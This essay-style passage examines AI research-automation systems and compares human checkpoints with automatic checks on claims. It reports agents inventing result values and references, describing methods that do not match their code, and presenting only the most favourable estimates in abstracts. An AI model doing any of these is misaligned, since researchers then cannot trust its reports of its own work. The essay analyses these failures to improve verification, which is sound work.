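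Accuracy can also be measured against the notes themselves. *ReasFlow* (2026), which describes a system for applied mathematics, uses a language model to judge whether every statement in a generated paper traces back to the research materials, and requires a quotation as evidence for each finding. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes an older system that uses ordinary software to link results in the text to the data and methods behind them.

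Later work on PaperWritingBench has so far judged only the quality of papers. In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran PaperOrchestra on 40 of the benchmark's papers to test a new way of reviewing drafts. Three people compared revised versions of six papers, and their agreement was 0.087 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Preferences that differ this much between judges are a poor substitute for checking a paper against its log.

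### Where writing becomes interpretation

A paper could mislead even if all its numbers were right, because writing it involves deciding what they mean. PaperOrchestra instructs the agent that writes the experiments section to explain "what works, what does not, and why". If the researchers' notes contain no explanation, the agent has to come up with one.

The literature review also involves interpretation. The outline agent has to suggest a weakness in each group of competing methods, write searches for papers that document it, and explain how the new method overcomes it. A search only for supporting papers is likely to find some, whether or not the weakness is important. Other instructions limit the paper's claims to the datasets in the log, which should prevent the worst exaggeration, but the agent still chooses the gap that the research is supposed to fill.

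*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows how an abstract can mislead even when its numbers are correct. A reviewer reran the analyses in the first drafts of five projects by autonomous agents and reproduced the reported numbers each time. The main criticisms were about interpretation. One abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another project, control tests with shuffled embeddings changed the outcome as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying such a result but did not apply it when presenting the gain in the abstract.

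Those agents had also done the research, so the cases are not a direct test of a machine writing up a person's work. But choosing the largest of four estimates for an abstract happens during writing, so a program working from someone else's log could make the same choice.

Automating only the writing makes most sense if researchers give the system their conclusions as well as their results, including their preferred explanation and remaining doubts. The system then has less to decide, and the researchers can check the abstract against their own conclusions. This saves less labour, though, because working out exactly what the results support is one of the hardest parts of writing a paper.

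Song and colleagues call PaperOrchestra an assistive tool and write that researchers must keep "full accountability" for the accuracy, originality and validity of the paper. They suggest that a future version could let researchers steer a draft by commenting on it in ordinary language. In the version they tested, however, language models provide all the criticism during revision, and the people who ran the experiments have no input until the paper is finished.

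## The case for human decisions at chosen points

A mistake in an experiment is hard to correct once the paper is finished. Supporters of human-in-the-loop systems therefore want a person to make a few important decisions during the run and leave everything else to the software.

Their argument goes like this:

1. A few decisions determine how much all the later work is worth.
2. Agents are weak at those decisions.
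3. People are better at them.
4. So a person who intervenes only at those points gains most of the benefit of constant supervision at a small part of the cost.

The first premise is partly a matter of logic, since a perfect analysis is worth little if the experiment didn't test the question. But which decisions matter most is an empirical question. The second and third premises are also empirical, and they are separate claims because an agent can be bad at choosing hypotheses without its supervisor being any better. The conclusion also requires that someone knows in advance where the important decisions will come up, or that the software can detect them when they do.

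As an invented example, suppose a paper depends on 23 independent decisions and is sound only if all of them are right. The system gets 20 routine decisions right 99% of the time and three hard ones right 70% of the time. The chance of a sound paper is then 0.99²⁰ × 0.7³, or about 28%. If a person makes the three hard decisions and gets them right 90% of the time, the chance rises to 60%. Making all 20 routine decisions perfect instead would raise it only to 34%. But if the person gets the hard decisions right just 75% of the time, the chance rises only to 35%, so the benefit of intervening depends heavily on the third premise.

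### Where AutoResearchClaw pauses

AutoResearchClaw, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, puts this argument into practice in unusual detail. It began as a fully autonomous system, and its developers added most of the human controls later. In their release notes, aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0*, they describe it as "no longer purely autonomous".

The system works through 23 stages. It turns an idea into a research goal and smaller questions (stages 1–2), finds and summarises papers (3–6), and identifies gaps in the literature and proposes hypotheses (7–8). It then designs the experiment, writes the code and plans the computing time (9–11), runs and repairs the experiment (12–13), and analyses the results and decides what to do next (14–15). Finally, it writes and revises the paper (16–19), then checks its quality, stores lessons for later runs, exports the paper and checks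 the citations (20–23). An earlier version with 12 stages gave the underlying model too much to do at once, while versions with more than 30 spent too much effort repeating the context.

Liu and colleagues describe seven modes, two of which they created for an experiment by splitting co-pilot mode in half.

| Mode | Where a person intervenes |
|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening (5), experiment design (9), final quality check (20) |
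| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening (5), hypotheses (8), experiment design (9) |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis (14), draft (17), final quality check (20) |
| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above, plus pauses when the system is uncertain |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases, eight stages in all |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages |

In co-pilot mode, a person first checks the papers the system has shortlisted. They then decide on the hypotheses, each of which comes with a measurable prediction and a result that would count against it. Next, the person reviews the experiment plan, including the existing methods it will use for comparison. After the experiments, they review the analysis and the draft, and finally decide whether the paper is good enough.

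Agents debate the hypotheses and the results before a person sees them. One agent proposes bold hypotheses, another checks whether they are feasible with the available time and hardware, and a third looks for weaknesses. Three other agents debate the results. Liu and colleagues added these debates because a single model tends to confirm its own hypotheses. The debates should save the supervisor some time, but the agents in their main test shared an underlying model, so they may also have missed the same problems.

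Early intervention can make an experiment feasible. On one topic, human input cut the plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the statistical tests. Human input also helped with a comparison of cross-validation methods, which had returned zeros for every method when run without it. In co-pilot mode, the guidance was to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest one could finish within the time limit, and that the paper made no claims that the logs didn't support. The methods then gave different results, and the system wrote a cautious exploratory paper about them.

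Co-pilot mode also scored highest of the seven in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but they scripted the human input instead of using a live researcher. The script included the right question, whether the cross-validation methods gave different results, which a live supervisor might not have thought to ask.

The choice of six points is also open to question. Co-pilot mode has no fixed checkpoint at stage 15, where the system decides whether to write up the results, adjust the experiment or go back for new hypotheses. The system can adjust the experiment up to ten times and change direction up to twice. Deciding to abandon a line of research seems at least as important as screening the literature, although a person can influence the stage 15 decision by commenting on the analysis just before it.

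The mode also has no fixed checkpoint for the code, where a paper's worth can depend on choices too small for anyone to think of as decisions. In the invented film-review study, the plan was sound, but a line of code shuffled the reviews. A person checking the plan at stage 9 would have had no reason to object, and at stage 14 the two nearly equal accuracies would have looked like an ordinary negative result.

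### When the system is confident and wrong

Problems can also arise away from the fixed checkpoints, so AutoResearchClaw has a rule called SmartPause, under which the system estimates its uncertainty at each stage and waits for a person when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold changes with experience, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and continues alone where the researcher nearly always approves. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the system measures uncertainty, and they did not test SmartPause separately from the rest of co-pilot mode.

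The rule can catch only the mistakes for which the system registers high uncertainty. Suppose a system makes 20 serious mistakes over many runs and registers high uncertainty for 12 of them. If a person corrects all 12, the other eight remain, with no warning to the reader. The rule could easily miss some of the faults in The AI Scientist's papers, such as the wrong graphics chip. It could also miss overlap between training and test data, which tends to produce high scores that give no obvious reason for doubt.

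Adjusting the threshold could make this worse. If a researcher approves a faulty analysis because it looks reasonable, the approval counts as evidence that the system can handle that stage alone. After enough approvals, the system stops pausing for approval and so receives few corrections that could reveal a wrong threshold. The six fixed checkpoints offer some protection because they do not depend on the system's confidence. Another safeguard would be to pause occasionally at random, even when the system is confident, and count how often it is wrong. Liu and colleagues do not describe such a check.

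Specific warning signs may be a better reason to pause than a general estimate of uncertainty. In the cross-validation run without human input, the software flagged that the methods had identical results and zero variance, but the run continued. A rule that stopped the run on that warning would have prevented the paper, regardless of the system's confidence.

### People in the laboratory

In biology, people usually stay involved because somebody has to do the laboratory work. Two systems that appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse, divide the rest of the work differently.

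*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* presents Google's system as a collaborator for scientists. A scientist gives it a research goal, and its agents propose, criticise and improve hypotheses. They rank the hypotheses in a tournament, using debates to compare them and chess-style ratings to score them. Other agents use a summary of what tended to win and lose to write better hypotheses. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three case studies, on new uses for existing drugs, new drug targets and antimicrobial resistance.

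A hypothesis earns a high rating by doing well in debates between language models, but it may still be false, so people have to decide whether it is worth testing in a laboratory. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes this arrangement as "scientist in the loop", in which researchers regularly use their judgement to direct the system.

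Robin automates more of the work. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data and can propose follow-up experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes how the team applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss. Robin proposed helping a layer of retinal cells engulf and clear away material, and suggested existing drugs that might do this. Laboratory tests supported ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. Robin also proposed a follow-up study of gene activity, which pointed to a possible explanation for the drug's effect.

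People chose the disease and did the laboratory work, but Robin made many of the scientific choices in between. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits Robin with selecting the drug candidates and producing all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the main text. "Human-guided" therefore describes Co-Scientist better than Robin, although Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams say a scientist would always be in the loop. People would make many more decisions in the preclinical and clinical trials that the suggested treatments would need.

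These biology successes are only weak evidence for human checkpoints in machine learning research. A laboratory test checks a hypothesis against evidence that no language model produced, whereas an AI scientist system in machine learning writes, runs and interprets the experiment itself. Some of the reliability of the biology results may therefore come from the laboratory rather than from human judgement. The hypotheses were also simple to state. Ars Technica summarises them as claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

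### Why advocates want people involved

Some support for human involvement comes from people who have built autonomous systems. In *Build AI Co-Scientists That Actually Help*, the developer of Curie, which automates scientific experiments without human input, writes that user studies and personal experience showed its usefulness was "very limited". The developer gives three reasons. The reasoning is hidden, so a small error in cleaning the data can spread through the whole analysis. A slightly ambiguous instruction can send the system in the wrong direction. And checking a large finished output can take as much work as doing the research oneself.

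The developer would prefer a system that breaks a task into small steps, states its assumptions at each one, and keeps a shared record that the user can inspect and correct. This convincingly explains why finished papers are hard to check, and it supports the first premise, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. But it supports frequent small checks as much as a few large ones.

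The post's other evidence is mixed. It cites an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. AI-assisted teams did about as well as unassisted teams, and both did better than teams in which AI led the work. This supports keeping people in charge, but by that account the assistance brought no measurable benefit. The post also cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, for the finding that human-AI combinations often perform worse than the best single actor. The post lists this as evidence against autonomous systems, but it is a warning about the kind of partnership that the post recommends.

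In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, says she expects the future to lie in interaction between people and agents, "where the human can scrutinize and contribute to the process". Jeff Clune predicts in the same article that AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people, who would become curators of the systems' discoveries. Both predictions could come true at different times, since Clune expects a lot of poor work in the short term.

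Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, goes further than Liakata or Curie's developer and rejects the phrase "humans in the loop". He argues that building an autonomous system and then adding people to check it makes them secondary in an activity that should be theirs. He prefers "AI in the loop", where people do the research and AI helps verify and strengthen it. By this standard, even AutoResearchClaw's co-pilot mode gives people too small a role, because they mostly react to the system's proposals. Hosseini also argues that claims about cheaper research often leave out the cost of human oversight and of redoing faulty work, which affects whether a few interventions really cost little.

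The most developed argument for human steering comes from physics. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch*, name three risks of automating everything up to the finished paper. An agent can improve a convenient measure without learning anything about the physical mechanism. The ideas that agents choose rarely prove good when carried out. Automated systems also tend towards narrow studies that lead nowhere. Zhu and Wu conclude that people should keep responsibility for "scientific taste", meaning the judgement of which conjectures deserve sustained computing time and what evidence would change our picture of the physics.

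In the SIMJECTURE system, the researcher sets the question, the scope and the budget. Agents then plan and run simulations, looking for a case that contradicts the researcher's conjecture, and can ask the researcher for direction when they need it. A conjecture must state a predicted range *P* for some quantity. The simulation gives a measured range *I*, which allows for numerical error. If *I* and *P* do not overlap, the conjecture is false. If *I* lies inside *P* in every case tested, the results support the conjecture for those cases. Otherwise the question stays open. If the agents revise a false conjecture, they must commit to the new prediction before running new tests, and they can't simply widen the range to fit the old results.

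In a trial on magnetic reconnection, in which magnetic field lines break and rejoin, the researcher supplied the hypothesis, a working simulation and the first tools for taking measurements from it. The agents chose which cases to test. The hypothesis predicted that a number describing how fast the process slows down would lie between −0.55 and −0.45. The agents measured values from −0.43 to −0.32, so the hypothesis failed. They proposed two replacements, which also failed their tests.

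The main study concerned the Z-pinch, in which a strong electric current squeezes a plasma. The plasma often radiates more energy than the kinetic energy of its collapse. The starting conjecture was that one form of magnetic reconnection accounts for at most 10% of this excess. An investigation of about 136 hours found that all heating from electrical resistance came to 12.74% of the excess. A less careful system could easily have reported that the 10% limit was broken, but the figure included heating unrelated to reconnection, so the conjecture remained unresolved.

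This is a good example of a clear question keeping research on course. It is weaker evidence for human steering during the run, because much of the checking in SIMJECTURE is automatic. In the reconnection trial, an AI reviewer blocked the result when a finer simulation changed the answer too much, and requested an even finer one. Zhu and Wu did not compare this approach with one in which agents chose the question, so their claim about taste rests on argument and other people's research.

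### When human judgement gets in the way

If early decisions determine the value of all later work, a bad one by a human can do as much damage as a bad one by an agent. A researcher who drops an unfamiliar paper at the screening stage, or rejects a strange hypothesis, may never find out what it would have led to. People tend to favour ideas that resemble what they already know, so a system that always asks them to choose could explore less than one that runs alone. SmartPause could add to this problem, because it gives a researcher who often overrules the system at a particular stage more chances to do so there.

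The strongest argument for letting machines search where people expect to find nothing comes from mathematics. Zhu and Wu begin with several recent results, including an AI-assisted construction that disproved Paul Erdős's longstanding conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician who trusted the conjecture might not have thought the search was worth the computing time.

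But people had chosen the problem, and Zhu and Wu point out that such searches work well where a proposed answer is much easier to check than to find. The example therefore supports having people choose the questions but counts against having them screen each attempt. Most machine learning papers have no such clear check, so a wider search may only produce more results that someone has to assess.

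The second premise is also temporary, because agents' weak points change as models improve. Older models often failed to write working code for The AI Scientist. When AutoResearchClaw ran without human input on 25 small machine learning problems, AI judges gave it 0.94 out of 1 for its code, 0.56 for running the experiments and 0.44 for analysing the results. This suggests that people should now spend more time checking results than reading code, although the judges were AI systems too. Even analysis may not need people for long, since ScientistTwo's critic agent traced one apparent success to unrelated training settings and discarded it.

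Observers also disagree about where the weak points are today. Zhu and Wu distrust the ideas that agents choose, whereas Clune told Scientific American that some of The AI Scientist's ideas seemed truly creative and that the system struggled with execution. Zhu and Wu's view implies that a person should choose the hypothesis, while Clune's implies that the person's time would be better used on the experiment. The answer probably varies with the model and the field, so developers would need to retest their choice of human checkpoints with each new model.

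One alternative is to let people intervene whenever they see a reason to. *Claw AI Lab* (2026) describes a system whose users watch the agents on a dashboard, inspect intermediate files and return the run to an earlier point if something goes wrong. This avoids having to predict where the important decisions will be, but someone has to keep watching. The developers compared the system with AutoResearchClaw on four topics and reported that two AI judges scored Claw AI Lab higher. However, they ran Claw AI Lab in fully autonomous mode, so the test did not measure whether human steering improves the work.

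## The case for automatic checks on every claim

A person supervising a run can approve a wrong number as easily as an agent can write one. Some developers therefore care more about whether each claim in the finished paper can be checked than about who steers the research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, similarly holds that the important question, now that agents attempt whole research projects, is whether anyone can trust, or even check, the results.

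In *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey written mostly at MIT, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) argue that a paper should claim no more than the strongest available check can support. A computer can verify a mathematical proof step by step, and software can rerun a machine learning experiment. In much of physics and chemistry, a simulator or instrument gives only partial evidence about the physical world, and in biology the decisive test happens outside the system, in a laboratory or clinic. When checks are slower and more indirect, the paper should be more cautious and the system should do less on its own.

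The survey calls breaking this rule "closure failure", which means presenting a question as settled when the evidence only partly answers it. Better language models could make the problem worse, because smoother prose hides the gaps. Criticism from an AI reviewer that reads only the draft does not solve the problem. The reviewer may notice that a claim looks weak, but it cannot find out whether the experiment ran correctly without checking something outside the text, such as code or data.

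Beneventano and colleagues base this argument on their reading of the literature and made no measurements of their own. They still want people to judge framing and novelty. The argument implies that systems with stronger checks should make fewer false claims, and other researchers have begun to test this prediction.

### Checking numbers and citations

Liu and colleagues describe AutoResearchClaw's results registry in detail. It works in four steps:

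1. While the experiments run, software records every value they produce, including each repetition and the average and spread for each condition (each of the set-ups under comparison).
2. Software fills the paper's results tables from this list. The writing agent can read the list but cannot change it.
3. Once a draft exists, a checking program extracts every number from the text and looks for it among the recorded values for the same condition.
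4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the program rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

In the invented film-review study, the registry would hold 84.1% for the sorted reviews and 84.3% for the unsorted ones. A draft that gave 86.1% for the sorted reviews would fail. A draft that swapped the two figures would also fail, because the program checks each condition separately.

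A registry shows only that a program reported a value, so the program itself also needs checking. AutoResearchClaw cuts off network access while experiments run so the code cannot download ready-made results. The code must report its measurements through a tool it cannot edit, and an earlier check looks for results typed directly into the program.

The system also blocks drafting when it has no usable results. In the comparison of seven modes, 13 of the 70 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load and plans too ambitious for the time available. Getting no paper may frustrate a user, but getting an invented one would be worse. Liu and colleagues defend the block but want later versions to report what went wrong.

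AutoResearchClaw checks each citation against up to four databases. It looks up the reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, in CrossRef, then searches OpenAlex for a similar title. It can also look up a preprint number on arXiv, and it uses Semantic Scholar as a last resort. A language model then judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The software deletes references labeled hallucinated.

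A claim still needs support after its reference is deleted. Liu and colleagues inspected 20 generated papers for defects and found a few empty citations where the software had removed the source but left the claim.

### What happened without the checks

Liu and colleagues also tested AutoResearchClaw with its checks removed. They ran each version three times on each of ten machine learning topics, without human input and with GPT-5.3-codex as the underlying model, and kept the best-scoring paper for each topic. Three of the 10 papers produced with the checks scored at least 5 out of 10, the mark for acceptance, compared with 5 of the 10 produced without them. A manual audit found that 3 of those 5 contained values that did not appear in any measurement record.

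Only two of the accepted papers from the unchecked version were free of invented values, compared with three from the checked version, so by this measure the checks did not reduce the number of sound papers. Ten topics are too few to show whether checking changes the acceptance rate, and the average scores were close (5.62 with the checks and 5.48 without). The invented values are stronger evidence than acceptance rates or scores because the auditors looked for them directly.

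Keeping the best of three runs may have made fabrication look more common than it is in a single run. If invented results raise a paper's score, choosing by score will tend to favor papers that contain them. The same would happen to anyone who ran an unchecked system several times and submitted the highest-scoring paper.

### Linking claims to evidence

A registry can confirm a number without confirming the sentence around it. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, describe a Google system that attaches evidence to every factual claim while it writes. They set a different requirement for each of four kinds of claim:

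- A cited work must exist and must fit the paper's description of it.
- A number must match a recorded output.
- A description of a method must match the code.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have support.

ScientistOne first writes an outline in which each factual claim has a tag naming its source, such as a line in the experiment log. Software checks that the source exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for faults that simple matching would miss, such as exaggeration or an unfair comparison, and the system rewrites or drops the claims that fail. Once the full paper is written, the system checks every claim again, because rewording can change its meaning.

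In 15 papers, this second check matched 627 of 639 numbers to the log. Meng and colleagues found that at most four of the other 12 were real mismatches, and the rest were false alarms. However, the check allows differences of up to 5%, so it would accept a claimed accuracy of 88% when the logged accuracy was 84.1%. An error of that size could easily be larger than the difference between two methods.

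Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems that all used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The systems worked on five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud services. The auditors reran each program to see whether it reproduced the paper's score and looked up every reference. They used language models to compare the method sections with the code.

| System | Scores reproduced | Invented references | Method matches code |
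|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-free | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne did best, but its developers designed the audit and adapted the other systems to these problems. They warn against comparing The AI Scientist's result in the last column with the others, because its usual workflow was a poor fit for the problems. DeepScientist had the second-best record on scores, yet about a fifth of its references did not exist, which illustrates why each kind of claim needs its own check.

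AutoResearchClaw's results are especially useful for judging a registry because the system had one and still did poorly. Some of its scores could not be reproduced because programs lacked helper files when the auditors ran them separately. The other failures came from a modified scoring program and random variation, so the irreproducible scores were not necessarily invented. The mismatches between the described methods and the code are more serious. The writing agent worked from summaries of the experiments, without information on how the code solved the problem, and made up names and descriptions for the algorithms, which a paper could contain even if all its numbers matched the registry.

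In four of the seven failures found by the audit of The AI Scientist, the paper reported a score from a different version of the program than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted program scored 22.79. Both values came from real runs, so either would have matched an entry in a plain list of measurements. A registry therefore has to record which program and which condition produced each number.

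ScientistOne's checks also missed some problems. One paper described a search guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" also got through, because the checks work best on statements that can be checked against a log. Even well-documented evidence can be thin. ScholarPeer, the automated reviewer, gave the system's papers an average of only 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. Missing comparisons with published methods were among the problems it reported most often in the five systems' papers. Nam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ScientistOne, criticise it for being unable to extend its own analysis.

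According to Beneventano and colleagues, the older system data-to-paper links every number in a paper to the line of code that produced it. In the film-review study, a reader could use the log to confirm the 84.1%, while a link to the code would lead them towards the program that shuffled the reviews. They would still have to recognise the shuffling as a mistake. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, which automates some of this inspection by matching a paper's claims to its code and then running the code to collect evidence.

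In *XScientist*, Luo (2026) proposes keeping a project's whole history, as programmers do for code with Git. Each hypothesis, experiment, observation and claim becomes a record with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone alters the record, the hash no longer matches. A correction creates a new record linked to the old one, and failed experiments stay in the history. Hidden markers in the paper link claims to experiments, though Luo stresses that a marker does not show that the experiment supports the claim.

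This history could expose selective reporting. A paper that reported only the best of ten runs might pass a check of its numbers and code, but XScientist's history would show the other nine if the system had recorded them.

Luo tested the protocol on 20 runs with a public breast cancer dataset, making six damaged copies of each run with faults such as altered code or a changed result. XScientist's combined checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. Ordinary Git did equally well but listed only the changed files, while XScientist's reports identified which link or value was wrong.

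Neither approach protects against a dishonest owner. Luo acknowledges that someone who controls all the records can invent a consistent history and calculate matching hashes. An outside verifier's signature could prove that a record had not changed since it was signed, but a badly designed experiment would still be invalid.

### Eight identical zeros

AutoResearchClaw's study of cross-validation contained no invented results, yet it had a problem that a registry cannot catch. The study was meant to find which form of cross-validation works best when data are scarce, but all eight forms gave a bias of exactly zero. Bias is the gap between a method's average estimate of a model's accuracy and the true accuracy, and it should differ at least slightly between ways of splitting a small dataset.

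Real data would almost never produce eight identical zeros, but a faulty program could, for example by subtracting each estimate from itself. The paper's numbers matched the 51 named measurements that the run saved, but they would not have helped a reader choose a method.

The developers had anticipated this kind of failure and instructed the coding agent to run a small trial before the full experiment, to check that the main measure differs between conditions. But in this run the system finished the paper despite the warning, then gave it 4 out of 10 in the final quality check, below the mark for acceptance. The run with scripted human guidance scored 8 on the same topic.

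Making the warning stop the run would deal with identical zeros but not with the mistake in the film-review study, where the two accuracies differ slightly, as real results do. To catch that mistake, a program would have to test whether the two conditions presented the reviews in different orders, and somebody would have to think of that test for this particular study.

Automatic checks are best at finding faults that look the same in every paper, such as a reference that doesn't exist or a number with no record. It is much harder to write a general-purpose check for whether an experiment tests its question, because the answer depends on the question. The main weakness in the case for relying on automatic checks is that they can remove much of the fabrication from a paper but leave a useless experiment in place.

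### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, automatic checking comes closest to settling a result. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place, so a finished proof should not contain "sorry".

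OpenAI's 2026 releases show how much difference automatic checks make. In February, the company published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company announced solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. This time, according to Quartz (2026), the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten results, none containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people at the company still helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness.

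Under the MIT survey's rule, a proof that Lean has accepted can support a firmer claim than one that an expert still needs to read, even if both come from the same company. Readers should treat a proof that nobody has formalized as unconfirmed until an expert has checked it, though it may well be correct.

Most claims in machine learning can't be checked the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A computer can verify that a program reached a certain accuracy, but no proof can establish that a new training method will help on data nobody has tried.

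Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. Lean verifies the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. As a crude example, suppose a theorem should cover all whole numbers greater than 5, but the formal version also requires them to be less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is true whatever it claims about them, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Real mistakes of this kind would be harder to spot, because they could lie deep in the definitions, but looking for them is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

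## Does human intervention improve the papers?

A fair test of human intervention would run one system on the same research questions with and without a live person, then have independent experts grade the papers and look for errors without knowing which ones had human help. Luo argues that any comparison of research systems must also hold constant the task and its data, the underlying model and budget, the tools, the judge, and how failed runs are counted. Nobody appears to have published a test that meets all these conditions.

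Liu and colleagues have come closest to answering this question, because they ran AutoResearchClaw on the same topics in all seven modes. These range from no human input (Full-Auto) through input at six chosen points (co-pilot mode) to approval of all 23 stages (Step-by-Step).

### Seven modes on ten topics

The system ran once in each mode on each of ten topics, with GPT-5.3-codex as the underlying model. Liu and colleagues list the topics as small machine learning questions, such as how to tune a random forest, with experiments that take under ten minutes on one processor core. Elsewhere, they say the ten topics include reinforcement learning and finance, but neither is on the list. Each valid paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 counted as acceptance. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

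| Mode | Stages with input | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted, as a share of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics | Average score if failed runs count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 | 3.22 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 | 5.03 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 | 3.42 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 | 3.05 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 | 5.82 |
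| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 | 3.40 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise acceptance rates of 25% without human input, 87.5% in co-pilot mode and 50% when humans approved every stage. They conclude that well-placed human input "consistently outperforms" both extremes.

Those percentages leave out the runs that produced no valid paper. Co-pilot mode's 87.5% is seven papers out of eight, because two of its ten runs failed. Step-by-Step had no failures, so its 50% is five out of ten. Someone choosing a mode cannot know in advance whether a run will fail, so the more useful counts are 2, 7 and 5 accepted papers from ten topics. Counting failed runs as zero changes the average scores even more, cutting co-pilot mode's lead over Step-by-Step from 2.08 points to 0.63. Zero is a harsh score for a system that produces no paper when it has no results,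 so a fair estimate of the lead probably lies between those two figures.

Seven accepted papers against five is very little evidence that co-pilot mode is better than Step-by-Step. Every mode worked on the same topics, so the evidence for co-pilot mode would be strongest if it succeeded on all five topics where Step-by-Step succeeded, and on two more. Even then, if the modes were equally good, both of the extra topics would favour co-pilot mode a quarter of the time, as often as two coin tosses both land heads.

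The gap between co-pilot mode's seven successes and Full-Auto's two is more convincing. If co-pilot mode succeeded on both topics where Full-Auto did and on five others, the probability that all five would favour it by luck is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If the two modes never succeeded on the same topic, which is the least favourable case, the probability of a split at least this lopsided is about 9%. The test therefore gives moderate evidence that this guidance raised the scores compared with no guidance, and hardly any that six interventions are better than 23.

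On topics where both modes being compared produced a paper, co-pilot mode scored 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto and 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step on a ten-point scale. These differences are large, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much they varied from topic to topic, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

Gate-Only may be the most practical option in the table. With human input at only three stages, it produced five accepted papers, as many as Step-by-Step, and had no failed runs. Liu and colleagues recommend it to people who want to intervene as little as possible.

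### How much the results vary by chance

Some modes are identical for most of a run, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much luck matters. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto both run without help until stage 14, when the system analyses its results. Their experiments should therefore fail about equally often, yet Full-Auto produced eight valid papers and Post-Experiment only six. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower number to the fact that late input cannot supply missing evidence, but this doesn't explain why Full-Auto, which had no help at all, lost fewer papers. Guidance at stage 14 may have made the system stricter about what counts as a usable result, or the difference may be chance.

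Before drafting begins, Gate-Only and Pre-Experiment differ only in that Pre-Experiment also has human input on the hypotheses. This extra help should not reduce the number of finished papers, but Gate-Only finished ten and Pre-Experiment eight. The previous pair also differed by two topics, as did co-pilot mode and Step-by-Step in accepted papers.

Rerunning the system without a person can also produce high scores. In the best-of-three test without human input, the ten papers averaged 5.62 and the seven that were not accepted each scored below 5, so the three accepted papers must have averaged more than 7. A typical co-pilot paper scored about the same, although the two tests may not have used the same judge.

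AutoResearchClaw's memory also complicates the comparison between modes. The system stores lessons from each run, including human feedback, and adds them to its instructions for later runs. Liu and colleagues do not report whether they cleared these lessons between modes. If they did not, a Full-Auto run could have benefited from advice given in another mode, and whichever mode ran last would have had the most lessons to draw on.

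### A scripted supervisor

The "human" input was scripted, which kept the quality of the advice constant. But this also excluded the ways a real supervisor is most likely to fail, such as getting tired, misreading a plot, or approving an analysis because it looks reasonable.

Liu and colleagues also do not report whether whoever wrote the script had already seen the unaided runs. If the writer knew about the identical zeros in the cross-validation run, the improvement on that topic is partly due to hindsight, which a researcher supervising a new project would not have.

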